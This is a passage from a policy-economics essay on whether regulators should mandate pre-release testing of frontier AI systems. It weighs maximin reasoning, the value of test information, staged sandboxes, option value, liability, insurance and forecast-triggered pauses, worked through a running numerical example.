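The first objection is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. Sunstein answers that real precautions are rarely so cheap. The important question is whether regulators should follow maximin when it is expensive, which would mean dropping Rawls's condition about gains. He says it is far from obvious that they should.

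A second objection to maximin, which economists raised against Rawls, is that it makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. For example, maximin would choose an option that is certain to turn out very bad or almost terrible over one with a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. Sunstein rejects the objection because the example supplies probabilities, while defenders of maximin recommend it for cases without them. But he accepts that the objection can work when uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is small.

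In the running example, a regulator who follows maximin forbids the release of the AI system whether the upper bound on p, the probability of catastrophe, is 5% or one in a billion, as long as the threat still counts as realistic. If p is really 0.1%, the ban gives up about $19 billion in expected value.

The third is Friedman's objection that Knightian uncertainty does not exist, because choices imply probabilities. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, uses it to reject the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. He adds a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a catastrophe happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and are certain to get back only $1. To avoid sure losses like this, a person's betting odds have to obey the rules of probability.

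The obvious reply is to refuse the bets. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker can't refuse to decide. That is true, but one decision reveals very little about what the policymaker believes. A regulator who forbids the release might believe that p is 3% or 30%, or might have no view and be following maximin. Sunstein replies with his example of the urn.

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is the fourth, that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, and he suggests 2% to 30% as a possible range for catastrophic outcomes from a pandemic or climate change. He grants that this would limit Gardiner's argument to exotic cases, but replies that such cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. The running example isn't an exotic case, because its range for p is narrower than Sunstein's 2% to 30%.

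### When little is lost by following the rule

Sunstein also considers a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend its whole budget on one or a few of the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for dangers that are almost certain. AI regulators could face a similar problem, because each new model brings another possible catastrophe. Forbidding ten systems like the one in the running example would cost $200 billion in lost benefits.

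Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, but a country that can easily absorb the $10 million loss should probably allow it. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't require giving up a great deal. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

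Sunstein presents this as a rough cost-benefit analysis that works without probabilities. In the running example, a ban gives up $20 billion to avoid a possible loss of $1 trillion, a ratio of 50 to 1. In expected value, the ban is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe, p, is above about 2%. A regulator who accepts the ban on the ratio alone is either treating p as at least that high or giving the catastrophe extra weight.

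Giving the worst case extra weight is a reasonable alternative to strict maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to support versions of the precautionary principle that give more weight to worst cases without ignoring other outcomes. For instance, a regulator could count every dollar lost in a catastrophe as two. The regulator would then count it as a benefit that an imperfect test makes the catastrophe less likely, and the mandate's breakeven probability would fall from 1% to 0.5%. The regulator would still have to defend choosing two rather than, say, ten, which would lower the breakeven probability to 0.1%.

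## Testing as a way to learn before release

A regulator who applies best guesses, breakeven points or worst cases to a decision takes the evidence about the system as given. A test produces new evidence, and the regulator can wait for the result before deciding. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision in the light of that result:

value of information = average value of the best choice after each result − value of the best choice without the test.

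The expected value of knowing the test result can't be negative, because the regulator can ignore the result. It is zero when the same choice is best whatever the test shows. Even a very accurate test is therefore worthless to a regulator who would release the system even if it failed, or withhold it even if it passed.

### What the test is worth in the running example

The regulator can release the system untested, test it and release it only if it passes, or withhold it. Suppose 20% of catastrophic systems and 1% of harmless ones fail the test.

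If p is 1%, then 1,000 of every 100,000 such systems are catastrophic and 99,000 are harmless. If 200 of the catastrophic systems and 990 of the harmless ones fail the test, the probability that a failed system is catastrophic is 200 / 1,190, or about 17%.

The regulator should stop every system that fails, even though five out of six are harmless, because releasing a failed system has an expected value of 83% × $20 billion − 17% × $1 trillion, or about −$151 billion. Since 1.19% of systems fail, being able to stop them is worth about $1.80 billion per system tested. The test costs $2 billion, so a regulator who believes that p is 1% does slightly better to release the system untested. Without false alarms, being able to stop failed systems would be worth exactly as much as the test costs.

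The same calculation for other values of p gives:

| p before the test | p after a fail | p after a pass | Best choice without a test | Value of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.08% | Release | Almost nothing |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 0.40% | Release | $0.8 billion |
| 1% | 17% | 0.81% | Release | $1.8 billion |
| 2% | 29% | 1.6% | Withhold | $3.4 billion |
| 5% | 51% | 4.1% | Withhold | Nothing |

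The break-even point, where releasing and withholding the system are equally good, is a p of about 1.96%. If p is 0.1% before the test, a failure raises it only to about the break-even point, so the regulator has practically no reason to act on the result. If p is 5%, a pass lowers it only to 4.1%, so the regulator should still withhold the system. The test is worth most, about $3.7 billion, when p starts at the break-even point. It is worth more than its $2 billion cost only when p is between about 1.1% and 2.2%.

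That is a narrow part of the range from 0.1% to 5%, but the regulator can widen it by reducing delay, which accounts for most of the $2 billion cost. If evaluators could finish before the planned release date, only the $0.4 billion for the testing itself would remain, and the test would be worth its cost for any p between about 0.3% and 2.4%.

A better test would help more when p is high. At p = 5%, testing beats withholding only if it stops at least about two-thirds of catastrophic systems. A ban is currently the minimax-regret choice, because its largest shortfall in expected value for p between 0.1% and 5% is about $19 billion, compared with $23 billion for testing. Testing would become the choice if its detection rate rose above about 28%, which would bring its largest shortfall below $19 billion.

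The regulator's willingness to act on results matters as much as the test. Suppose the test catches 40% of catastrophic systems but the regulator stops only half of those, so the detection rate is 20%, and suppose the regulator also ignores half the false alarms. Acting on every failed test would then double the value of testing at p = 1%, to $3.6 billion, with no improvement in the test itself. If developers only have to test and report, the regulator has no release decision to make, so the value of testing depends on what other people do with the results.

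The regulator still needs a starting value for the probability p to work out how a test result would change it.

### Limited release as a test

Some harms appear only when people use a system. A regulator can look for them by letting a limited group use it before everyone else. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out when such a trial is worthwhile and who should decide on it.

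The model has one developer, many identical households and two periods, the short run and the long run. In each period the developer chooses how many households may use the system. Users benefit, but each additional user increases the harm to everyone else, for example through fraud or political polarisation. Nobody knows how large that harm is. The developer expects less of it than society does, and bears no more of it than a single household.

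Releasing the system to μ households in the first period produces information about the harm with probability

(μ / κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that would guarantee it and α lies between 0 and 1. If κ is a million and α is one-half, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 users has a 50% chance. The first few users are therefore the most useful.

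If society expects the benefits to exceed the harm, it should release the system to everyone at once. If it expects more harm than benefit, a limited trial is still worthwhile. The trial causes some expected harm in the first period, but it may show that the system is safe enough for everyone to use in the second.

An unregulated developer may also choose to run a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026. But the developer ignores most of the harm to other people, so it runs trials that are too large or skips them. It may also go on to release a system that society would want withdrawn.

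### Why taxes fail and a two-stage rule works

Economists usually recommend taxing activities that harm bystanders. If the developer had to pay for all the harm its system caused, it would have a reason to take that harm into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works perfectly in their model when the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the harm.

Charging the developer for harm after it occurs fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. A developer who expects $1 million of harm will plan for a $1 million bill, even if the regulator expects $100 million. The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. The developer would still run too large a trial, because it overestimates the chance of approval and so overvalues the trial. To correct for this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's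 beliefs. But the regulator can't observe those beliefs, and the developer, if asked, would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

The solution that Guerreiro and colleagues propose is to control the number of users directly:

- Before release, the regulator allows full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it limits the system to a trial of the size that is best for society.
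- After the trial, the regulator uses the results to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the limit allows. (A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer who chose the wrong number of users would have the same effect, but it would be a limit in all but name.)

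The rule still works when developers can't pay for all the damage they cause. Taxes on actual harm deter less in that case, because a company can't lose more than it has. This matters for catastrophes, since hardly any company could pay a $1 trillion bill.

### What the two-stage rule assumes

The model's most important assumption is that the developer can reverse a limited release, so a system withdrawn after the trial does no harm in the second period. A company that runs the system on its own computers can cut off access within minutes, but one that has published the weights, the numbers that determine the system's behaviour, can't recall the copies. Withdrawing a system also can't undo any deaths that occurred during the trial.

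Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period carries no weight. In that case, the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the others, without a trial. This is a rather crude way to represent irreversibility, because it also ignores any benefits in the second period.

In the model, harm is also proportional to the number of users. Suppose a trial covers 1% of the eventual users and p is 1%. If the danger grows in proportion to use, the expected loss during the trial is $100 million. If one malicious user or one escape from the developer's control could cause the whole catastrophe, the expected loss might be as high as $10 billion, the same as for full release. The model allows for catastrophic harm, but not for a small trial causing all of it. Proportional harm is a sensible approximation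 for fraud or polarisation but a poor one for a biological weapon, for which tests that expose nobody outside the laboratory are a much better way to begin.

The model also favours testing by assuming that a trial has no fixed cost, so a small trial is always worth running when the alternative is to withhold the system. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed cost, some systems would be neither tested nor released. In the running example, where the test has a fixed cost of $2 billion, this happens when p is 3%, because release would have negative value even after a pass and the test would not be worth paying for.

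The model also measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule holds back harmless systems. The two-stage rule is therefore a good way to handle disagreement between developers and a regulator who has an estimate of the harm, but it doesn't help a regulator who has no estimate.

### Whether learning is a reason for delay or for speed

Economists disagree about whether a government that expects to learn more about AI should slow its adoption. Much of the disagreement is due to different assumptions about where the new information comes from.

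In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024), governments learn about a technology's risks as time passes. The technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't go back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. In the model, governments should therefore let it spread gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage.

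Their numerical example starts with a 20% probability that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't abandon it. Learning is slow at this rate. The probability that the technology is disastrous is still about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

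In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology spreads more slowly because they assume the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. The present value of permanent damage is the yearly damage divided by the gap between the discount rate, which is 4%, and the technology's growth rate. That gap is 1.4 percentage points in the slower case and 0.2 in the faster one, so the present value is 71 times the initial yearly damage in the first case and 500 times in the second. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, so it would be a mistake to read it as a timetable for AI.

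*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that people often learn about a technology's harms by using it. In the first of its model's two periods, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so slower adoption means slower learning. If society can abandon AI after discovering the harm, it should adopt AI faster than it would if there were nothing to learn.

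His argument is surprisingly strong in the running example. Suppose the regulator can release the system for a year and keep it for a second year only if it proves harmless. At p = 3%, the first year has an expected value of −$10.6 billion, but the second adds $19.4 billion, so the release is worthwhile overall. If the two years count almost equally, release is justified up to a p of about 3.8%, compared with 2.0% when the regulator can't learn from the release.

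But in this calculation the regulator learns that the system is catastrophic by suffering the $1 trillion catastrophe, so reversible adoption only prevents a second one. Gans is mostly concerned with other harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which governments can often notice while they are still small. His argument is persuasive for those harms but weak for a disaster that gives no warning.

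Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how each way of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period, compared with no learning. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence.

| Source of information | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the public | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
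| Laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A testing mandate relies on laboratory tests. On this analysis, the chance to learn from them justifies a delay when release is irreversible and the regulator would otherwise have allowed it. A pessimistic regulator would have withheld the system even without the chance to learn.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when their subject behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They are less informative about AI's effects on people, who change their behaviour in response to it. Laboratory tests could show whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but they could not easily predict how a new social media algorithm would affect public debate. He still considers better laboratory tests a promising policy aim, because they may be the cheapest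 way to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and that governments might then want to experiment in a few industries.

### Sandboxes and the "wait and monitor" zone

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company may offer a new product for a limited time or to a limited number of customers. A 2020 World Bank survey found 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries (Kaivanto, 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*).

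Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" differently, to mean a rule that lets industries where AI could do little damage use it freely and makes the others wait until a set date. Such a rule would make sense for a chatbot that companies want to use in both advertising and power stations, but it can't do much about a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

The number of users can change in several steps, rather than staying fixed until a single final decision as in the two-stage rule. In a 2025 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo studied regulators who don't know how companies learn about their own products. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, the best policy that is robust to this uncertainty is a sandbox whose limits change over time. A regulator might, for instance, let 1,000 vetted users try a model, then 100,000, and then everyone, with each step depending on the results of the previous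 one. This policy relies less on the regulator's initial estimates, but each step must still be small enough that the harm would be survivable if the model turned out to be dangerous.

Kaivanto analyses the choice with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to decide how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. The regulator can make two mistakes, stopping a harmless system and releasing a harmful one. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the regulator should stop a system when the evidence is more probable for a harmful system than for a harmless one by a factor of at least

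(1 − p) / p × (cost of wrongly stopping) / (cost of wrongly releasing).

In the running example, stopping a harmless system costs $20 billion and releasing a catastrophic one costs $1 trillion. At p = 1%, the factor required to justify stopping the release is 99 × 0.02, or about 2. A failed test has a factor of 20, meaning it is 20 times as probable for a catastrophic system as for a harmless one, so the regulator stops the release. A pass has a factor of only 0.81, so the regulator releases the system.

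At p = 0.1%, the required factor is almost exactly 20, so a failed test is barely enough to justify stopping the system. At p = 5%, it is 0.38, so the regulator should stop even a system that passes. These decisions match those from the value-of-information calculation, but the formula shows more clearly how they depend on the losses from the two mistakes.

When the required factor is so low that practically any evidence would lead the regulator to stop the system, Kaivanto calls for a red light without waiting for more research. When it is so high that practically no evidence would, he calls for a green light. He recommends "wait and monitor" for the amber zone in between. The zone is wider when scientists are better at telling harmful systems from harmless ones. If their tests were no better than chance, there would be no amber zone, and the regulator would have to choose based only on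 the probabilities and potential losses.

Evidence should affect the decision in the amber zone, but waiting for it may not be worth the price. In the running example, a test result would change the decision for any p between about 0.1% and 2.4%, though the test is worth the $2 billion over only about half of that range.

Kaivanto argues that a sandbox keeps a product in the amber zone because the sandbox's small scale limits the harm from wrongly allowing the product. He doubts that this works for general-purpose AI models, which have so many good and bad uses that a regulator can't list the possible mistakes or say how bad each would be. He found no sandbox that explicitly covered such models, and concludes that any that did would need to be based on a different theory.

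This is a serious objection to a precise calculation, including the one in the running example, which replaces all those possible mistakes with a single loss of $1 trillion. It is a weaker objection to testing for particular dangers, because evaluators don't need a complete list of a model's uses to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon.

### The value of keeping options open

Making an irreversible decision now has a hidden drawback, because it removes the chance to choose differently after learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this in 1974 with the example of a wilderness that someone wants to develop. If the government preserves the land this year, it can still allow building next year, but if it allows building now and later discovers how valuable the wilderness was, it can't bring it back. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists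 use the term "quasi-option value" for the benefit of waiting to learn more, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later.

To see how large it can be, extend the running example to five years and ignore discounting. A harmless system now brings $20 billion a year, or $100 billion in all. A catastrophic one still causes a loss of $1 trillion soon after release. The developer plans to publish the weights, so the release is irreversible, and a year of research would show for certain which kind of system it is. At p = 5%, the expected values are:

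| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | $45 billion |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | $26 billion |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, release only if harmless | $76 billion |
| Never release | 0 |

A regulator choosing only between releasing the system now and never releasing it would approve it, but waiting for the research is worth $31 billion more than releasing now. The quasi-option value, which is the difference in value between waiting with and without learning, is $50 billion. Immediate release is justified up to a p of about 9% if the regulator must choose between now and never, but only up to about 2% if the regulator can wait and learn.

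The result depends on how much the research reveals. If it identified only 20% of catastrophic systems, waiting would be worth $36 billion, and the regulator should release the system at once. The research would have to identify at least 38% to justify the year's delay. A 30-day review has no quasi-option value if nobody has a useful test to run during it. A government that delays a release to learn should therefore make sure someone is doing the research.

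More uncertainty doesn't always justify more caution. Kaivanto describes work published in 2000 by Christian Gollier and his co-authors on substances that accumulate and do harm later, such as greenhouse gases. They found that greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter early limits only if people have certain attitudes to risk. With the form of preferences that economists use most often, this requires people to be no more than moderately risk-averse (a coefficient of 1 or below). Very risk-averse people might consume more today because they expect better information to protect them later.

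The running example covers a single year and treats a ban as worth zero, but a regulator who withholds a system in January can still release it in December if the evidence improves. A temporary hold is therefore worth more than the table of outcomes shows, as long as the opportunity lasts. The regulator also has to count any irreversible harm from waiting, such as a foreign competitor releasing an equally dangerous system in the meantime, or patients dying for lack of a drug that the system could have helped discover.

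## The case against mandatory testing before harm is shown

Sceptics of testing mandates would let developers release AI systems freely and have governments regulate or order compensation only after someone has shown real harm. An article in Communications of the ACM calls this "permissionless innovation". Sceptics argue that restrictions imposed in advance could deprive people of life-saving benefits.

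In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the risk from AI as capable as humans, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They conclude that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates.

That is a good reason to distrust any particular value of p, but it doesn't by itself favour untested release. Sceptics need a further reason to make untested release the default, and a common one is that AI's benefits are known while its catastrophes are speculative. This is partly right, since earlier models have been useful and none has caused a catastrophe. But the benefits of an unreleased model are also a forecast, though a better-informed one.

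### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a stronger reason in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A government that forbids trials until someone proves them safe gives up the safety people would have gained from them. Wildavsky thought governments should try to prevent the dangers they can predict well and rely on recovering from the rest. On his view, deep uncertainty is a reason for less prevention, the opposite of what advocates of precaution conclude.

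His argument can be very strong in the running example. Suppose half of all catastrophic systems would first cause a smaller accident, and that the regulator would then stop them in time. Testing would help only with the other half, so the mandate's breakeven probability would double from 1% to 2%. If four in five would cause such an accident first, it would be 5%, the top of the regulator's range. Waiting for harm would then be at least as good as testing at every p in the range, and better than a ban as well. (This assumes that the early accidents do little damage and that the test is equally good at catching both kinds of system.)

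The dispute is largely about how often a small accident would come before a large one. The hacking of Hugging Face last summer suggests that some dangerous behaviour appears early. But the first successful use of an AI model to build a biological weapon could be the catastrophe itself. Trial and correction works only if people survive the errors and can still correct them. Economic models of reversible adoption rely on the same condition.

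Someone must also have the power to act on the warning. A government that plans to wait for evidence of harm therefore has a strong reason to adopt an emergency power to halt a model, even if it rejects mandatory testing.

### Whether regulators can recognise danger

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI to reduce existential risk would hold back progress because regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous.

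If he is right about finished models as well as research, a test is nearly worthless. The regulator would stop catastrophic and harmless systems at the same rate, which is no better than stopping them at random. With both rates at 1%, the mandate would beat untested release only if p were above about 20%. But this argument is awkward for sceptics, because it implies that a regulator who can't tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, and who thinks p is 5%, does best to forbid them all.

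Medicine is the usual example of a field where regulators can recognise danger. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether frontier models could go through approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which bases its decisions on trials that companies must run. This approach suits drugs because a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. Regulators also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials often include enough patients to measure how often those harms occur.

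An AI product is harder to define because, after a model's release, other companies can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. The regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. If a developer updated its model every month and each update needed a 30-day review, the model would almost always be under review. If only the first version needed a review, people might soon be using a version that nobody had tested. Frequent changes also make it harder to combine evidence, because an accident with one version may reveal little about the next.

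Regulators also cannot list all the harms in advance. Carpenter and Ezell cite what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event they remember. They compare adversarial testing of AI to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

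These are good reasons to expect a low detection rate, but not a rate of zero. If evaluators caught 40% of the systems that would cause a listed kind of catastrophe, and half of all catastrophic systems would cause some other kind, the detection rate would still be 20%, as in the running example, provided that the regulator stopped every system they caught.

Enforcement is also hard, even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody supervises AI developers on anything like that scale.

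Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI. The FDA took decades to develop its methods. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect and remove products already on sale, and review before sale began only in the 1930s, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 Americans. In 1962 Congress also required proof of effectiveness. A sceptic could call this a successful case of trial and correction, but the country was still able to learn from these mistakes, terrible as they were. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the most severe AI risks may create conditions that are hard to escape, and so may call for strict rules from the start.

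In the early draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, a government could learn about testing mandates by trying one.

### The best case

Policymakers who focus on worst cases when writing rules can neglect equally extreme good outcomes. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, the legal scholar Arden Rowell points out that policymakers have a large literature on managing catastrophes but none on "wonders" or "miracles", such as a cure for cancer.

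Suppose the system in the running example also has a 1% chance of producing a medical breakthrough worth $1 trillion over the year, if it causes no catastrophe. This adds $10 billion to its average benefit. A 30-day delay would cost about $0.8 billion more than before, so the mandate's breakeven probability would rise from 1% to about 1.4%.

The possible breakthrough is a much stronger objection to a ban than to testing, because a ban would lose all of its benefit and testing only a month's worth. Including it would raise the probability of catastrophe above which a ban beats testing from about 2.2% to 3.3%. Accounting for best cases therefore makes testing less attractive compared with free release, but more attractive compared with a ban.

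### What testing costs and what delay costs

Preparing a report for regulators may cost far less than waiting for approval, though critics often quote a single figure for the cost of regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives an example from American environmental law. A 2014 government report put the average time to complete an environmental impact statement at 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, while the statement itself cost between $250,000 and $2 million.

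Estimates of the paperwork for AI rules are also fairly low. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that developers report to it on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The newsletter post *AI 2027*, which opposes such rules, cites an estimate of up to 1,140 hours of work per business, or $228,000 at $200 an hour. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. But those estimates were for products such as recruitment software, and legislators had not yet added the duties for general-purpose models.

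None of these figures measures the cost of searching a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The running example assumes that this search costs about $0.4 billion and attributes the rest of the $2 billion to delay. The next table keeps the cost of testing fixed, varies the delay, and leaves out false alarms.

| Delay to release | Total cost per system | Breakeven probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4 billion | 0.2% |
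| 30 days | $2.0 billion | 1.0% |
| 60 days | $3.6 billion | 1.8% |
| Six months | $10.4 billion | 5.2% |

The two middle rows match the NSA's review period in the American AI Security Act, first without the extension and then with it. A six-month wait would not be worthwhile at any p in the regulator's range unless the extra time raised the detection rate.

A developer's revenue gives a rough idea of what delay costs society. A new model that earns $12 billion a year earns an average of $1 billion a month. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in Anthropic's policy framework, a month's revenue is about $42 million. These figures leave out what users gain beyond the price they pay. But most customers can keep using the previous model during the review, so they lose only the improvement.

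O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI to make much of the compliance work cheap. AI systems could run evaluations, search other models for weaknesses and write the required reports. They expect some burdens to remain, because some tests need people and automation can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law. In the running example, free testing would lower the breakeven probability only from 1% to 0.8% if the 30-day delay remained.

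They also suggest an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can do most of the compliance work. For example, a law might ban the export of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary determined that an automated test could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

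This trigger would be a good way to avoid imposing an expensive rule too early. But the test in the running example is far less accurate than the trigger requires, so the mandate wouldn't take effect, however high p was. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could bring in regulation too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before the tools for automated compliance.

### Large firms and foreign rivals

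Large companies can bear a fixed testing cost more easily than small ones. A $400 million test is 2% of the benefit of a $20 billion system, but it would make a $300 million system not worth releasing. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against rules that become "regulatory moats" around established companies. Privacy law provides some evidence for this concern. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's data protection rules led about a third of apps to leave Google's store.

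Legislators try to protect small companies by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. When people proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, a training run of that size cost about $100 million, so a company that could afford one could probably afford some tests. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies cross the threshold and lose that protection. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work better when there are only a few firms to watch, so a mandate that drove out small developers could become easier to enforce even as it reduced competition.

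A mandate could also move development abroad, which would be an example of Sunstein's warning that removing one worst case can create new risks. If a foreign developer released an equally dangerous system half the time the regulator stopped a catastrophic one, the effective detection rate would fall to 10% and the breakeven probability would rise to 2%. Carpenter and Ezell consider common minimum standards more important for AI than for medicines, because the harm from a model can spread across borders. They also note that countries with weaker rules sometimes move towards stricter ones, as European countries eventually did with American drug standards.

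Companies and governments that fear a catastrophe might hold back without a mandate, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race can remove this restraint. In a simple case, two rivals would each suffer half of the $1 trillion loss, whoever caused it. The first to release earns the whole $20 billion, and p is 5%.

- A rival that releases first can expect to earn $19 billion and lose $25 billion, for a total of −$6 billion.
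- A rival that waits while the other releases earns nothing and still expects to lose $25 billion.

Releasing first is therefore better by $19 billion. Doubling the size of the catastrophe wouldn't change that difference, because it would lower both totals equally. Each rival releases, even though the two together can expect to lose $31 billion. Tan calls the conditions that lead to this the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects that smaller disasters wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take almost everything. If so, sceptics can't rely on developers to correct themselves after an early accident.

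The result depends on each side assuming that the other will go ahead. If a rival could count on the other to wait, it would prefer to wait too, because waiting would yield zero and releasing would lose it $6 billion. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back when the expected cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first, as it does here. He replies that their model describes the situation before a race has begun.

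Within one country, a mandate can provide the missing assurance because it binds both companies. This is a good answer to sceptics who trust developers' own caution. But the mandate doesn't bind a foreign rival, who could use the 30 days to release first. The model therefore supports a mandate for domestic competitors and an international agreement for everyone else.

### Liability and insurance

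A government could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how much to test. The regulator would not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because each developer would rely on its own judgement. This would also avoid a fixed review period.

The main difficulty with liability, which also weakens taxes on harm, is that hardly any developer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. If a developer with $100 billion of assets cared only about its own losses and had to cover the test's $2 billion cost itself, it would pay for the test only if it believed p was above 10%. Tan argues that liability can still deter a developer from causing extinction, although nobody would be left to sue, because the same faults could also cause smaller disasters and the developer can't know beforehand which will happen. This is plausible, but in his model with two rivals,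 liability closes the suicide region only when it reaches their combined loss, which is the full $1 trillion in the running example.

Compulsory insurance could make more money available to pay for harm and give insurers a reason to check developers' work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm as well as pay for it. An insurer can charge risky customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But insured companies may become less careful because someone else will pay, and insurers competing for customers may charge too little. Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers.

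Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this by itself. He recommends that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer they own jointly. He would also forbid them to use an insurer that covers only its own parent company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.

His proposal replaces one mandate with another, and the insurer would still have to estimate p. For full cover in the running example, expected claims would be $1 billion if p is 0.1% and $50 billion if p is 5%. A $1 billion premium would leave the developer most of the system's $20 billion benefit, while a $50 billion premium would make the release unprofitable. An insurer could therefore block the release based on the same disputed number that a regulator would have used.

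### Regulation that depends on forecasts

The economist Jason Abaluck also wants to avoid a general ban, but he would not wait for harm. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he proposes that regulators act when the forecast probability of a catastrophe rises too high.

A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models inside secure environments, with access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried out its plans. For example, they might estimate the chance that a developer's model, released without extra safeguards, contributes to a biological attack that kills at least a million people within a year. Developers would need permission for any training run or release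 whose forecast risk exceeded a set level. Abaluck thinks the most natural response to a high forecast is to pause development until it falls, and human auditors could examine the system during the pause.

This has an advantage over a fixed review because systems with low forecasts would face no delay. Abaluck leaves the threshold for a pause to later work, saying only that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action. Breakeven analysis could supply a provisional threshold. In the running example, the regulator would require a test if the forecast exceeded about 1% and forbid the release if it exceeded about 2.2%.

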